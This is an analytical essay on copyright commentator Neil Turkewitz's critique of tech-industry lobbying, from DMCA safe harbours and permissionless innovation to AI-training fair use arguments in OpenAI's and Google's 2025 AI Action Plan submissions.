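# Neil Turkewitz's critique of tech-industry lobbying on AI and copyright

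## Permissionless innovation and Turkewitz's early criticism of internet companies

Neil Turkewitz is a US copyright commentator and former recording-industry executive. He argues that technology companies treat the need for a copyright owner's consent as an obstacle to innovation and present that view as public policy. His early criticism focused on search engines and platforms that host users' uploads. The dispute has since moved to AI training, in which developers copy large collections of text, images, sound or video and process them to adjust a model's internal values. Many authors and musicians say developers should ask first and pay. Developers reply that the law allows the copying, or should. OpenAI and Google argued this in 2025 in comments on the AI Action Plan, the Trump administration's AI policy programme.

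Turkewitz spent about three decades at the Recording Industry Association of America (RIAA), the trade body for US record labels, and left in 2016 as executive vice president for international affairs. Sherman (2016), in *A Tribute To RIAA's Neil Turkewitz And An Extraordinary Career*, credits him with leading the association's work on several international agreements that strengthened copyright, including TRIPS, the World Trade Organization's treaty on intellectual property. Later that year Turkewitz joined the International Center for Law & Economics, a research centre, and began writing for the blog Truth on the Market, as its founder announced in Manne (2016), *Truth on the Market welcomes our newest blogger, Neil Turkewitz*. He has also published on Medium and in The Hill. The centre's current profile, *Neil Turkewitz*, describes him as president of his own consulting firm and a member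 of the Artist Rights Alliance.

Someone with that career knows copyright law well and has reasons to want more of it. The RIAA now lobbies on AI, according to RIAA's *International*. Turkewitz's background matters because he asks readers to discount what technology trade groups say about the public interest.

### The copyright rules in dispute

Copyright gives the owner of a work the exclusive right to copy, adapt and distribute it, and to perform or display it in public. Anyone else generally needs the owner's consent before doing these things. Owners usually give consent through a licence, an agreement that permits a use, often for payment. A right to object afterwards is weaker, because the owner must first find out about the use and then act.

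US law also permits some copying without consent, as fair use. Courts decide each case by weighing four statutory factors: the purpose and character of the use, including whether it is commercial; the nature of the work; how much of it the user took; and the effect on the work's market or value. Some countries have a text and data mining exception, which allows people to copy works for computer analysis, though owners can sometimes opt out.

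The Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) of 1998 created separate protections, called "safe harbours", for companies that store what other people upload. A platform does not owe damages for its users' infringement if it meets certain conditions, which include removing infringing material when the owner sends a notice. Sag (2017), in *Internet Safe Harbors and the Transformation of Copyright Law*, finds that this notice-and-takedown system changed the incentives of platforms, users and owners so much that copyright now works quite differently online than in traditional media. In his early writing, Turkewitz starts from the same observation and objects to the change.

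### Two meanings of permissionless innovation

In its engineering sense, permissionless innovation means that anyone may build on the internet without asking the people who run its networks. *Permissionless Innovation* (Daigle, 2014), a post for the Internet Society, a non-profit that promotes an open internet, contrasts this with closed telecommunications networks, where only the local operator could build and offer a new service. Tim Berners-Lee, for example, wrote the software for the World Wide Web without asking a central authority for permission, and people who found it interesting downloaded it.

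The draft outcome document of NETmundial, a 2014 conference in Brazil on internet governance, called for continued permissionless innovation, and many commenters took the phrase as an attack on the rule of law and on intellectual property. Daigle replied that it had never meant that. Someone who launches a service still has to work within technical standards, operating practice and local law, but doesn't need a gatekeeper's permission. The post gives Daigle's own views, but it quotes an Internet Society paper to the same effect. The Internet Society accepted that copyright applies online, but its paper cites *Sony v. Universal Studios*, the Supreme Court case about home video recorders, for the view that inventors need not bear the burden of justifying a new exception to owners' rights.

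Adam Thierer, then a researcher at the Mercatus Center, a market-oriented research centre at George Mason University, gave the phrase its meaning in policy debates. In *Permissionless Innovation*, Thierer (2014) asks whether inventors must get approval from public officials before they release something new. He argues that governments should allow experiments by default, deal with problems as they appear, and put the burden of proof on anyone who wants to regulate in advance. The opposing view, which he calls the precautionary principle, is that a technology should be held back until its developers show that it will do no harm.

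Thierer would still rely on tort, property, contract and consumer protection law, all enforced after the fact. A firm that sells a dangerous product would pay for the damage instead of applying for permission to sell it. In a 2017 talk, published that year by the Technology Liberation Front as *Does Permissionless Innovation Even Mean Anything*, he conceded that advocates often define the term loosely, and said that most of them mean something like "don't rush to regulate."

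Neither definition removes the need for a copyright owner's permission. Some people had begun to use "permissionless innovation" as if it did, and Geoffrey Manne, who founded the centre that Turkewitz later joined, objected in Manne (2014), *Permissionless innovation does not mean "no contracts required"*. One of his examples was Aereo, a company that streamed broadcast television over the internet. When Aereo lost in the Supreme Court, its chief executive asked whether the country was moving towards a system in which technology needs permission. Manne wrote that the executive really wanted to avoid having to ask the programmes' owners. He compared a copyright licence to a lease, saying that nobody complains about needing a landlord's permission to rent space. He allowed two exceptions, since fair use is permissionless by definition and a true monopolist's power to refuse might sometimes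 be a problem.

Manne also added a correction that complicates his case. He had learned that Vint Cerf, one of the internet's designers, coined the term with private obstacles in mind. In 2009 Cerf had praised a network on which companies could launch services without negotiating with internet providers. The engineering sense of the term therefore did limit one group of private owners, the internet providers, and it is easy to see why people extended it to owners of songs and films.

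### The same rules online and offline

Turkewitz's first post at Truth on the Market was about the Internet Association, a lobbying group for Google, Facebook, Amazon, eBay and others. In November 2016 the group gave the incoming Trump administration a ten-page policy "roadmap". Its letter to the president-elect, Internet Association (2016), put the internet sector at 6 per cent of the economy, or nearly $1 trillion of GDP in 2014. The group announced its closure in 2021, which Techdirt's *The Internet Industry's Most High Profile, But Least Successful, Trade Group Dissolves* (2021) welcomed. After his first post, Turkewitz also criticised the advocacy group Public Knowledge at Truth on the Market.

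Turkewitz (2016), in *The Internet Association's vision for the future*, objected that the association presented its members' wish list as a plan for everyone's welfare, though he did not object to lobbying itself. His main evidence was the association's inconsistency about old laws. It wanted Congress to rewrite the Electronic Communications Privacy Act because that law was 30 years old and technology had overtaken it, but to leave the DMCA safe harbours alone, although they dated from the era of dial-up. Turkewitz reasoned that if age counted against the privacy law, it also counted against the copyright law, since the trade in creative work had changed at least as much. He accused the companies of choosing among old rules "based on unilateral advantage" and called for a theory of accountability that would cover the whole internet.

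The inconsistency is real, but it is not enough to prove Turkewitz's point, because age alone does not show that a law has failed. A lobbyist could answer that the privacy act no longer worked while the safe harbours still did. Turkewitz also says that Congress adopted the safe harbours before any of the association's main members existed, but two of the companies he lists, Amazon (founded in 1994) and eBay (1995), already did.

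He supplied the missing argument later, in a submission to the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, a US agency, on behalf of a coalition of musicians, authors and academics. In the published excerpt, *Change Needed Before Net Can Drive Creativity and Prosperity, say Musicians, Academics*, he grants that the safe harbours rested on a sound principle, which was to protect companies that neither knew of nor controlled what users uploaded. But he argues that they also rewarded companies for deliberately avoiding this knowledge. He adds that a takedown comes only after the damage is done, and that users soon upload the same file again.

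The dispute with Tim Wu, a law professor and writer on internet policy, was about Encrypted Media Extensions, a common interface through which browsers can play video protected by digital locks. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets web standards, was considering making it a standard. Wu asked Berners-Lee, who chaired the consortium, to add a covenant protecting people with a legitimate reason to bypass the locks. Wu feared that the standard would otherwise help powerful companies shut out competitors, much as Microsoft had nearly done with its browser.

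Manne and Turkewitz (2017), in *Are rules incompatible with the web?*, replied that the comparison failed because Microsoft was a single firm that controlled the desktop, whereas any supplier of digital locks could use the new interface. They added that the standard did not require anyone to lock anything, that the major browsers already included it, and that a viewer who encountered a lock in a browser was no worse off than one who opened Netflix's app. Wu had also argued that the effects of laws against breaking digital locks were hard to predict, so harm to competition was possible. Manne and Turkewitz called opposing a change on that ground "the Precautionary Principle on steroids."

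Here Turkewitz was using Thierer's vocabulary to defend a tool that copyright owners wanted, so he evidently had no general objection to letting new technology go ahead by default. The reply was weaker on the covenant itself. US law forbids people to break digital locks, even for some purposes that would otherwise be lawful, and Wu worried that a standard way of applying locks would extend that law's reach. Manne and Turkewitz set the point aside because the consortium was not debating the law. But the ban comes from the DMCA, the same 1998 act whose safe harbours Turkewitz regarded as a relic and wanted to reopen. His complaint that the Internet Association picked among old rules to suit itself therefore applies to some extent to this reply too.

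Wu also did not think the internet stood outside the law. He and Jack Goldsmith had written *Who Controls the Internet?*, which Wu (2017), *Strategic Law Avoidance Using the Internet*, describes as a chronicle of early attempts to defy the legal system online. Two months after the exchange over digital locks, Turkewitz quoted the book to support his own position.

The occasion was *Google v. Equustek*. Equustek, an industrial equipment maker in British Columbia, was trying to stop Datalink from selling goods based on trade secrets stolen from Equustek. Datalink ignored court orders, left the province and kept selling from unknown locations. A court then ordered Google, which was not a party to the case, to remove Datalink's websites from its search results worldwide. In June 2017 the Supreme Court of Canada upheld the order by seven votes to two.

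In an op-ed for The Hill, *Canadian ruling dictating Google's worldwide search results is far from unprecedented*, Turkewitz contrasted the ruling with John Perry Barlow's 1996 "Declaration of the Independence of Cyberspace", which told governments that they had no sovereignty online. Turkewitz thought that Barlow's vision had failed and had given companies "ideological cover" for harmful conduct. He saw Google's claim that a Canadian court could not bind it elsewhere as a legal version of the same idea. The judges instead reasoned that, because the internet has no borders, only a worldwide order would work.

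Turkewitz (2017) explains the legal reasoning in *Why the Canadian Supreme Court's Equustek decision is a good thing*. Global businesses have always had to obey the law of each country in which they trade. When two countries' laws conflict, courts apply comity, the custom of respecting foreign law out of courtesy unless it offends domestic policy. The Canadian judges asked whether there was a serious issue to try, whether Equustek would suffer irreparable harm without the order, and which side would suffer more from the decision. Google could not name a law that the order would make it break, and it acknowledged that most countries would probably recognise intellectual property rights and see the sale of pirated goods as wrong. Turkewitz called the ruling a shield for free expression because an order that offended another nation's core values would fail the same test. He wanted the "technology-neutral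 application of laws" instead of "tech exceptionalism", the belief that cyberspace is exempt from them.

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, had warned that China or Iran might copy the ruling to censor the whole web. Turkewitz replied that such governments already censor without a Canadian precedent, and that following the Canadian reasoning would restrain them. This fairly answers the charge that the ruling has no limits, but it doesn't answer other objections. EFF also complained that Google now had to remove speech under Canadian law even if no American court could issue a similar order. Geist's *Global Internet Takedown Orders Come to Canada* (2017) reports that the two dissenting judges thought the order was ineffective, that Equustek had alternatives, and that a supposedly temporary injunction had become permanent. ARTICLE 19's *The Equustek case explained*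 calls the order disproportionate because it enlisted a third party to restrict what people everywhere could find. A lawyer could make the dissenters' and ARTICLE 19's criticisms of an order against a newspaper or a warehouse, so they don't depend on Barlow's view of cyberspace. The Canadian judges had found no conflict of laws, but one appeared within months, when a federal court in California blocked enforcement of the order in the United States on the ground that US law protected Google from it.

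### How far the criticism reaches

In an essay from the same period for the Australian site Content Café, Turkewitz wrote that theories of permissionless innovation "justify the theft of our creations." He was more careful in the coalition's submission, where he objected to people "misapplying" the idea so that it came to embrace lawlessness, which implies that it has a proper use. He also wrote that getting out of the way of private actors must remain a core element of governments' internet policy, though he thought it inadequate on its own.

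On that reading, his criticism does not apply to permissionless innovation in the engineering sense. Someone who starts a music service without asking a network operator, and licenses every song, has innovated without permission in exactly Daigle's sense. Using unlicensed songs would infringe copyright, and the openness of the network would be no defence.

Thierer's policy sense is more open to Turkewitz's criticism because Thierer prefers remedies that come after the fact, while copyright normally requires the user to ask first. Notice and takedown is one such remedy, and Turkewitz argues that it comes too late. Goldfus makes a similar criticism outside copyright in *Permissionless Innovation*, arguing that regulators act slowly and the effects of a new technology take time to show, so a policy of waiting for harm ends in a rearguard action. However, in an August 2020 post collected in Technology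 Liberation Front's *Open Source, Open Standards & Peer Production* (2023), Thierer separates his policy default from the "engineering ideal" of a general freedom to connect and tinker, and says that platform owners should still be able to assert property and contract rights in court.

Turkewitz's remedy could still hinder permissionless innovation in the engineering sense in practice. At the end of 2017, EFF's Jeremy Malcolm wrote that platforms could not operate as they did without the safe harbours. In *Disruption, Fear and Slippery Slopes*, Turkewitz agreed and said that this was the point of changing them. He asked for the responsibility that people would expect offline, "Not more, and not less." But a company that must look out for infringing uploads has to pay for staff, software or licences before it can open to the public, and that cost is harder for a newcomer to bear than for Google.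 Fewer people could then afford to build services, even though they would not need a network operator's permission.

By March 2018 Turkewitz had made consent the centre of his case. In *On the Internet, Everyone Is A \_\_\_\_(fill in the blank)* (2018), an essay republished by the MPA, the film industry's trade association, he wrote that twenty years of internet governance had tolerated "the circumvention of consent" in the name of innovation. That charge is persuasive against a site full of other people's complete recordings, but less so where the copying might be fair use. As Manne had conceded, the law does not require permission for fair use.

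## Turkewitz's case against AI companies, academics and advocacy groups

The platforms that Turkewitz first criticised stored what their users uploaded, but a developer that trains an AI model makes the copies itself. It can't blame someone else for the copying, and Congress did not write the DMCA safe harbours for that situation, so developers in the United States rely mainly on fair use. The demand for consent is therefore the part of Turkewitz's early criticism that applies most directly to AI training.

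In social media posts in October 2025, Turkewitz responded to Meta's wish to remove "frictions" by asking where consent fitted in. Asking owners for permission inevitably slows developers down, because owners may refuse, so a company that wants to remove frictions should say whether they include the power to refuse. If training is fair use, Meta can answer that owners have no such power over training. But using the word "frictions" skips that argument and makes a contested right sound like an administrative matter.

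### Consent and Sora 2

Turkewitz's posts that month also discussed OpenAI's handling of copyright in Sora 2, its video generator. Shortly before the launch, OpenAI told talent agencies and studios that the app would use their copyrighted characters unless they opted out, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised by Music Business Worldwide. But it promised not to generate recognisable public figures unless they opted in. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, said the company's general approach was "to treat likeness and copyright distinctly." The talent agency WME opted out its entire roster.

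OpenAI soon moved towards asking copyright owners for permission first. eWeek's *OpenAI Is Going To Let Copyright Holders Opt Out of Sora 2* reports that its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised owners more "granular control", similar to the opt-in system for likenesses. He also suggested that owners might gain from what he called interactive fan fiction. A Japanese trade association that represents Studio Ghibli and Bandai Namco, among others, then complained. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI replied that it had set up guardrails to stop the app generating well-known characters without their owners' consent.

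This helps Turkewitz's case in one respect. OpenAI could have asked the studios for permission instead of writing to tell them how to object, and it had required consent from the start to use a person's face. However, the new rules covered only the app's output. Blocking a cartoon character there does not undo any copying involved in training the model to draw it, so the rules did little for owners who object to training itself.

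### The Electronic Frontier Foundation's reply on licensing

EFF answered the demand for consent in an essay that Techdirt republished as *AI And Copyright* (2025). EFF argues that nobody should need "a permission slip to read a webpage", whether they read it themselves or use software. Researchers have relied on fair use for a decade to analyze large bodies of text by computer, and EFF argues that they could not find and negotiate with millions of copyright owners. It cites studies showing that such research is more common in countries whose law protects it.

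EFF's other main argument is that requiring developers to license everything would harm competition, because only companies with their own stock of material or a great deal of money could build large models. Its example is Ross Intelligence, a start-up that wanted to train a legal research tool on Westlaw's summaries of court decisions. Westlaw, the dominant service, refused Ross a licence and sued, and the lawsuit put Ross out of business. Getty Images similarly sued over the image generator Stable Diffusion and soon afterwards introduced a generator trained on its own library.

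EFF also doubts that artists would see much of the money. It cites reports that one label received over $400 million from Google and notes that the major labels together obtained 18 per cent of Spotify, but says that labels often do not pass such payments on to their artists. It quotes the writer Cory Doctorow, one of its advisers, who compares giving creators more copyright to giving a bullied child more lunch money, which the bully will take.

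The research argument is strong for text mining in universities but weaker for commercial models. EFF cites AlphaFold, which predicts protein shapes, but AlphaFold learned mainly from public protein databases, so having to license novels and songs would hardly have held it back. The cost of finding millions of copyright owners also doesn't justify skipping those who are easy to find, such as the studios that OpenAI contacted about Sora 2.

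In the lunch-money argument, consent is mainly a way to raise income. The argument doesn't address a musician who owns her recordings and would rather refuse than be paid. EFF would say she has no right to refuse, because it describes training as fair use and says publishers lack "any recognized legal right to control AI training". That legal position was in dispute when EFF published the essay.

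### Academics and the Restatement of Copyright

Several critics, including Turkewitz, extend their complaint about the companies to the companies' allies. The full charge is that academics present the law they would like as existing law, that advocacy groups speak for the public while serving company interests, and that both make company lobbying more credible. The charge against academics is most extensively documented in the dispute over the Restatement of Copyright, which Turkewitz joined with an essay in June 2021.

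The American Law Institute (ALI) is a private organisation that publishes Restatements, which summarise the rules that judges have developed in a field of law. Restatements have no legal force, but lawyers use them often and judges cite them, as Copyright Alliance's *ALI Copyright Restatement Project* explains. Copyright was an unusual subject because Congress has already written a detailed statute. The institute itself expected people to see it as an "odd project", according to *The Past, Present, and Future of the Restatement of Copyright*. A good summary of the cases may be the best text a judge can find when there is no statute, but it can compete with an existing statute by putting the law in other words.

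Karyn Temple, who then led the Copyright Office, wrote to the institute in January 2018 to express her "significant concern" (U.S. Copyright Office, 2018). She said the project appeared to create "a pseudo-version of the Copyright Act" and urged the institute to suspend it. Shira Perlmutter, who later led the office, wrote in 2021 that observers saw the process as poorly documented and asked whether the drafters' own views of what the law should be had influenced the text.

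Over a third of the participants resigned just before members approved the final sections in May 2025, by the Copyright Alliance's count. The alliance represents copyright owners, and its chief executive was one of those who resigned, but objections also came from well outside the industry. Four prominent copyright scholars, Jane Ginsburg, Shyam Balganesh, David Nimmer and Peter Menell, resigned as advisers and wrote of a "revisionist agenda". The American Bar Association's intellectual property section also withdrew. Another letter, published by the Copyright Alliance (2025), said that the drafters had "routinely disregarded and dismissed" comments from the Copyright Office and from judges.

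In *Restating Copyright*, by contrast, Sprigman, Gervais and colleagues, the professors who drafted the text and whom the institute calls Reporters, present its 83 sections as the result of more than a decade of collaboration between scholars, judges and practitioners. According to a post on The ALI Adviser, the Restatement starts with the statute and turns to case law where the statute is silent, incomplete or ambiguous. For instance, courts have decided how original a work must be to qualify for copyright and what an owner must prove to show infringement.

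That is a good answer to the complaint that nobody should restate a statute, but a weaker one to the Intellectual Property Owners Association's complaint that the Restatement often adopts minority interpretations without clearly stating the majority rule. If the association is right, a judge who trusts the Restatement could mistake a contested reading for settled law, as critics say academics do. The only way to find out is to check each section against the cases.

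The dispute matters for AI because the Restatement covers fair use, and a court could cite its revised fair use section when deciding whether training is lawful. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Restatement of Copyright*, a list of the office's letters to the institute, includes April 2024 comments on that section.

The dispute is much weaker evidence of an alliance with AI companies. The project began about seven years before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, so the drafters can't have designed it for AI developers. CreativeFuture (2020), a campaign group for the creative industries, wrote of the "machinations of the opponents of copyright". But Perlmutter and the advisers who resigned complained about the drafters' own opinions, and professors can hold a narrow view of copyright without a company encouraging them.

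### Public Knowledge and the public interest

Turkewitz's most detailed attack on an advocacy group also predates the AI dispute. In December 2016, the leaders of the House Judiciary Committee proposed improving the Copyright Office's computer systems and giving the office more authority to adapt its practices. Public Knowledge called for closer scrutiny of the plan, saying the office had "a documented history of regulatory capture", meaning that the industry it dealt with had come to control it.

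Manne and Turkewitz (2016), in *Public Knowledge’s Lonely Echo Chamber of Copyright Advocacy*, replied that the only documentation was a paper by Public Knowledge itself, which listed 13 people who had moved between the office and the copyright industries over 22 years. The office had about 400 employees, and other staff had left for technology companies. By comparison, some 325 Google employees had worked in government in 15 years. Manne and Turkewitz thought Public Knowledge wanted to confine the office to being an "objective referee" so that the group could steer copyright policy itself, and they called its claim to defend the public "a subterfuge". In their view, the office's job is to promote effective copyright protection, so siding with copyright is not a sign of capture.

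They are convincing about the 13 names. But the passage they quote from the paper also mentions "many specific examples" of the office acting as an advocate for owners, and they do not discuss any of these. Their account of the office's mission also creates a problem for critics of the Restatement, who cannot cite the office's objections as an impartial expert's judgment if the office is not neutral.

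In the post, Turkewitz accuses Public Knowledge of a hidden aim but does not mention corporate funding. The group receives some, and it publishes the names of its larger donors. Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI each gave at least $100,000 in 2024, according to Public Knowledge. Its donors also include companies and creators with large interests in copyright. Netflix gave at least $100,000, and Disney and the Writers Guild of America West gave smaller sums. Foundations provide most of the group's revenue, and it limits each company's gifts to 10 per cent of the group's annual budget. Public Knowledge's *2023 Annual Giving From Major Supporters & Sponsors* (2025) lists Chamber of Progress, a technology trade association, among the donors of $5,000 or more.

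These gifts are a reason to check Public Knowledge's arguments carefully, but they do not show that anyone bought those arguments. Manne and Turkewitz are badly placed to say otherwise, because they mocked the idea that 13 job changes could prove capture. The timing also makes a simple purchase less likely, since Public Knowledge was criticising the Copyright Office's closeness to copyright owners in 2016, years before OpenAI appeared on its list of donors.

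Nicholas Garcia, a lawyer at Public Knowledge, has since directed the same charge at Turkewitz's side. In January 2026 nearly 1,000 artists signed a newspaper advertisement that called generative AI "theft — plain and simple." The Human Artistry Campaign, a coalition that includes Turkewitz's former employer, the RIAA, organised it. In *Copyright and AI Policy Needs Precision, Not Panic*, Garcia and Luke Hogg of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, answered that the industry groups in the coalition speak for artists while mainly serving record labels and publishers (Hogg and Garcia, 2026). They recall that Universal Music demanded in 2007 that YouTube take down a 29-second home video of a toddler dancing to a Prince song. Universal fought the dispute as far as an appeals court, which ruled that copyright owners must consider fair use before sending such notices.

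Hogg and Garcia also ask what the theft is. If it is scraping public data, the issues are consent, access controls and security. If it is training, the issues are whether the use is "transformative", a central idea in fair use, and whether it replaces the market for the original. If it is a model's output, a court can look at whether that output infringes. They warn that a law based on the slogan would favour large copyright owners with catalogues to license and large technology firms that can afford to pay.

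Hogg and Garcia are right that "theft" blurs separate acts, and Turkewitz is open to the same criticism because his Content Café essay refers to the theft of creators' work. But the demand for consent remains even when the acts are separated. Hogg and Garcia list consent as an issue for scraping but not for training. Where consent is the concern, they recommend transparency and openness to "all forms of compensation", but reject mandates that would turn the internet into "a toll road". Under that approach, an owner might learn of the use and perhaps be paid for it, but could not necessarily prevent it.

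### The Chamber of Progress campaign

Industry money is easiest to see at Chamber of Progress, which calls itself centre-left and whose backers include Amazon, Apple, Meta and Google. In June 2024 it announced a campaign to defend fair use for both AI training and AI output. On the campaign's site, Generate & Create, the group promises to fight hostile lawsuits and legislation, and it features artists prominently. A video game designer says that all artists draw on existing work, and a disabled veteran defends a book she wrote with AI's help. The group acknowledges its corporate support on the site but says that partner companies have no seat on its board and no vote on its work. That limits the companies' direct control, but the group still needs to keep them as funders.

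The campaign's arguments are close to those of the digital-rights groups. When more than 10,500 creative professionals signed a statement against unlicensed training in October 2024, Chamber of Progress' *Undermining Fair Use Would Hinder Creativity and Competition* (2024) replied that licensing would damage creativity, competition and existing law. EFF's essay made the same three points four months later. Illusion of More's *Chamber of Progress* traces the campaign's message to the older argument for "remix culture", which claimed that online platforms freed creators from gatekeepers and is now applied to AI. The newsletter Disconnect calls anti-copyright activists an "unlikely ally" who once fought film and music lobbyists on behalf of ordinary people and now defend some of the biggest companies in the world.

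Similar arguments do not require a common plan, and the groups had been making theirs for a long time. EFF went to court with the law professor Lawrence Lessig after a record label used the DMCA to remove a lecture of his that contained short music clips. EFF and Public Knowledge were also founding members of Re:Create, a coalition for "balanced" copyright that Next TV covered years before ChatGPT in *Re:Create Coalition Formed to Promote 'Balanced' Copyright*. Disconnect's complaint is consistent with this record, since the groups may have kept their position while the companies that benefit from it grew. But the complaint is about the effects of that position and does not show that the groups hold it for the companies' sake.

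The groups and the industry have worked together openly in Re:Create. Its founders included two technology trade associations as well as library groups, and its *Advancing a Pro-Innovation, Pro-Creator, Pro-Consumer Copyright Agenda* (2025) still lists "technology companies large and small" among those its members represent. On AI, Chamber of Progress, EFF, Public Knowledge, library associations and six law professors signed a joint letter to Congress in September 2023 (R Street Institute, *R Street Signs Coalition Letter Expressing Concerns With Future AI Copyright Legislation*, 2023). In 2026, EFF's lawyers filed a friend-of-the-court brief in an AI training case for both EFF and Chamber of Progress (*Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation and Chamber of Progress*, 2026).

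The 2023 letter is the best evidence for the claim about credibility. It describes its signatories as "public interest organizations, creators, academics, and others", so Congress receives the message of a trade association, Chamber of Progress, with the support of librarians and professors. The letter also partly supports the charge about preferred law. It describes a duty to get permission for training as a new restriction that would expand copyright, although courts had not yet settled whether existing law already imposed that duty. But the letter also says that courts are the proper place to apply the law to AI, and it openly lists Chamber of Progress as a signatory.

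The advocacy groups do not share all of the companies' goals. In its essay, EFF calls for stronger antitrust enforcement, which it says neither "Big Tech nor Big Media" will propose, and for comprehensive privacy laws and better protection for workers. It also argues that licensing would help the largest technology companies by shutting out their rivals. Yet a trade association backed by several of those companies campaigns against licensing. The companies may prefer free material to paying for an advantage over rivals, and they also have past copying to defend. In October 2025 Chamber of Progress asked President Trump to have federal agencies oppose large class actions and heavy damages in AI copyright cases, according to Bloomberg Law's *Big Tech Group Urges Trump to Intervene in AI Copyright Suits* (2025). That request would help companies facing such claims, regardless of the effect on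 competition.

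## The OpenAI and Google submissions to the 2025 AI Action Plan

In March 2025 OpenAI and Google made their own case for unlicensed training to the White House. An executive order of 23 January had called for an AI Action Plan, and on 6 February the Office of Science and Technology Policy asked for public comments on what it should include. The plan's stated aims were to sustain "America's AI dominance" and to keep "unnecessarily burdensome requirements" from hampering private companies, so the request more or less invited companies to name rules they opposed. Comments closed on 15 March, and within a week the law firm Mintz (2025) reported 8,755 of them. NITRD (2025), the federal research office that collected the comments, posted 10,068 in April after removing duplicates.

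### OpenAI and the "freedom to learn"

OpenAI (2025) is a 15-page submission filed on 13 March and signed by Chris Lehane, the company's vice president for global affairs. Copyright is one of its five subjects, under the title "Promoting the Freedom to Learn". OpenAI uses the phrase for Americans' freedom to learn from AI, and in the same sentence asks the government to preserve AI models' ability "to learn from copyrighted material". Whether a developer may copy a novel to build an AI model is a separate question from whether Americans may learn from AI, to which few people would object. Matt Perault of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz later used the phrase in *Preserving the Freedom to Learn in AI* (Perault, 2026), where it first refers to a person's liberty to read without gatekeepers.

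OpenAI argues that its models do not replicate works for the public to consume. It says they extract patterns, linguistic structures and contextual insights to create something new, which does not erode the commercial value of the originals. This argument concerns two of the fair use factors, the purpose of the use and its effect on the market. OpenAI presents it as a description of existing law, which the government need only preserve. But six pages earlier, in a list of China's advantages, it complains that the United States does not "clearly protect AI training by statute". A company can be confident about fair use and still want more certainty, though it is then asking the government to do more than preserve existing law.

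It made four requests. The government should:

- shape international discussions of copyright and AI, and work to prevent "less innovative countries" from imposing their rules on American firms;
- assess how much data American firms can get, and whether other countries restrict it;
- encourage more access to data that the government holds or supports;
- monitor domestic debates and lawsuits, "weighing in where fundamental, pro-innovation principles are at risk."

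None of these requests is for a new exception from Congress. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI had called for "a clear copyright exemption", which may be what the company wants but goes further than its list. The request to weigh in on lawsuits probably mattered most, because courts decide fair use. The published plan did not mention the subject, according to Georgetown Law's *Trump Administration Unveils AI Action Plan*. In September 2026, however, Walled Culture's *US government argues that fair use applies to OpenAI's training of LLMs* reported that the government had taken OpenAI's side in court.

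OpenAI called the application of fair use to AI "a matter of national security". It pointed to R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, as a sign that the American lead was narrow. If Chinese developers have "unfettered access to data" and American companies lack fair use, it wrote, "the race for AI is effectively over." It also complained of "copyright arbitrage", in which China gains when democracies restrict training and Chinese developers ignore the restrictions. The European Union lets owners opt out of its text and data mining exception, and the British government preferred a similar rule at the time. OpenAI objected that both make the supply of data unpredictable, especially for small companies.

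### Google's request and the joint filing

Google filed on the same day but gave copyright a single paragraph. Its *Response to the National Science Foundation's and Office of Science & Technology* (2025) listed copyright, with privacy and patents, among the areas of law that can impede access to training data. Google praised "balanced copyright rules, such as fair use and text-and-data mining exceptions". It wrote that these allow training on copyrighted, publicly available material "without significantly impacting rightsholders" and avoid negotiations that are often "highly unpredictable, imbalanced, and lengthy". Its example was software that searches scientific papers for new hypotheses. Google recommended no particular law or government action in the paragraph, and said only that industry should have access to openly available data for what it calls "fair learning".

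The paragraph does not mention China or national security. Elsewhere, Google wrote of a "global AI competition", and it brought up China under patents, where it feared that foreign owners of wrongly granted patents could block American firms. But it wanted copyright exceptions to avoid the trouble of negotiating. That is a more ordinary commercial reason than OpenAI's, and arguably a more candid one, although Google did not explain which side the imbalance in negotiations favours, which is a relevant omission given its size. The two companies also differ on exceptions for text and data mining. Google counts them among the balanced rules and does not mention opt-outs, while OpenAI treats the European exception as a barrier because of its opt-outs.

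Both companies asked for more through AI Progress (2025), a coalition whose other members are Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Meta, Microsoft and Midjourney. It urged policymakers to affirm that training on publicly available works is "a protected fair use". It opposed a statutory licence, under which developers could use works on fixed terms and owners would receive royalties but could not refuse. The coalition argued that such a scheme would have to pay for billions of works, including anonymous and unclaimed ones. It also wanted a ban on government efforts to make companies disclose their datasets, because foreign competitors might learn from them. Such a ban would affect consent, because owners who cannot find out that a developer used their work can neither object nor sue.

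In 2023 both companies had taken a more modest position with the Copyright Office. OpenAI called legislative changes "premature at this time", and Google said that courts were "the appropriate first venues" for deciding how copyright applies. The Copyright Alliance quoted both statements in its own filing on the Action Plan. The companies did not flatly contradict themselves, because asking officials to affirm a reading of the law is different from asking for a statute. But nearly forty lawsuits were then pending, and the coalition wanted the White House to endorse an answer before the courts had given one.

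### The necessity argument

OpenAI does not set out its security argument in steps, but it can be put as four premises and a conclusion:

1. Leadership in AI is a national security interest of the United States.
2. Leadership requires training on a broad range of data, including copyrighted works.
3. Chinese developers will use such data whatever American law requires.
4. A duty to get permission would deny the data to American companies.
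5. Training should therefore be lawful without permission.

Evidence can support or weaken the claims about data, Chinese developers and the effect of a permission rule. Calling leadership a security interest is mostly a judgement about priorities, and the conclusion is a policy choice.

Both parties have supported this judgement about priorities. Edward Lee, a law professor at Santa Clara University, told a Senate subcommittee in July 2025 that President Biden had recognised the same priority as President Trump. Lee (2025), *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*, also cites a commission established by Congress, which warned in 2021 that China could overtake the United States in AI within a decade. Agreement on the goal does not settle how much others should give up for it. The AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI #11*, accepted that Chinese firms might gain from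 escaping some American rules, but thought OpenAI's framing went "beyond hyperbolic", because every industry would like to say that requirements help its competitors.

There is good evidence that more data makes better models. Lee traces the discovery to university researchers, who found after decades of work that larger and more varied datasets improved their systems. He also cites internal emails in which Meta's developers called a notorious collection of pirated books "essential" to matching the best models. But OpenAI needs the stronger claim that losing part of the data would lose the race, and its own submission gives some reason to doubt that. OpenAI writes there that a model's intelligence "roughly equals the log of the resources used to train and run it". By that rule, halving the resources lowers intelligence by the same fixed amount, however large they were to begin with. The rule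 is rough and covers computing power as well as data, so it can't be used to calculate the effect of a licensing requirement. It does suggest that losing some data would be a handicap rather than a sudden defeat, although a handicap could matter a good deal between close rivals.

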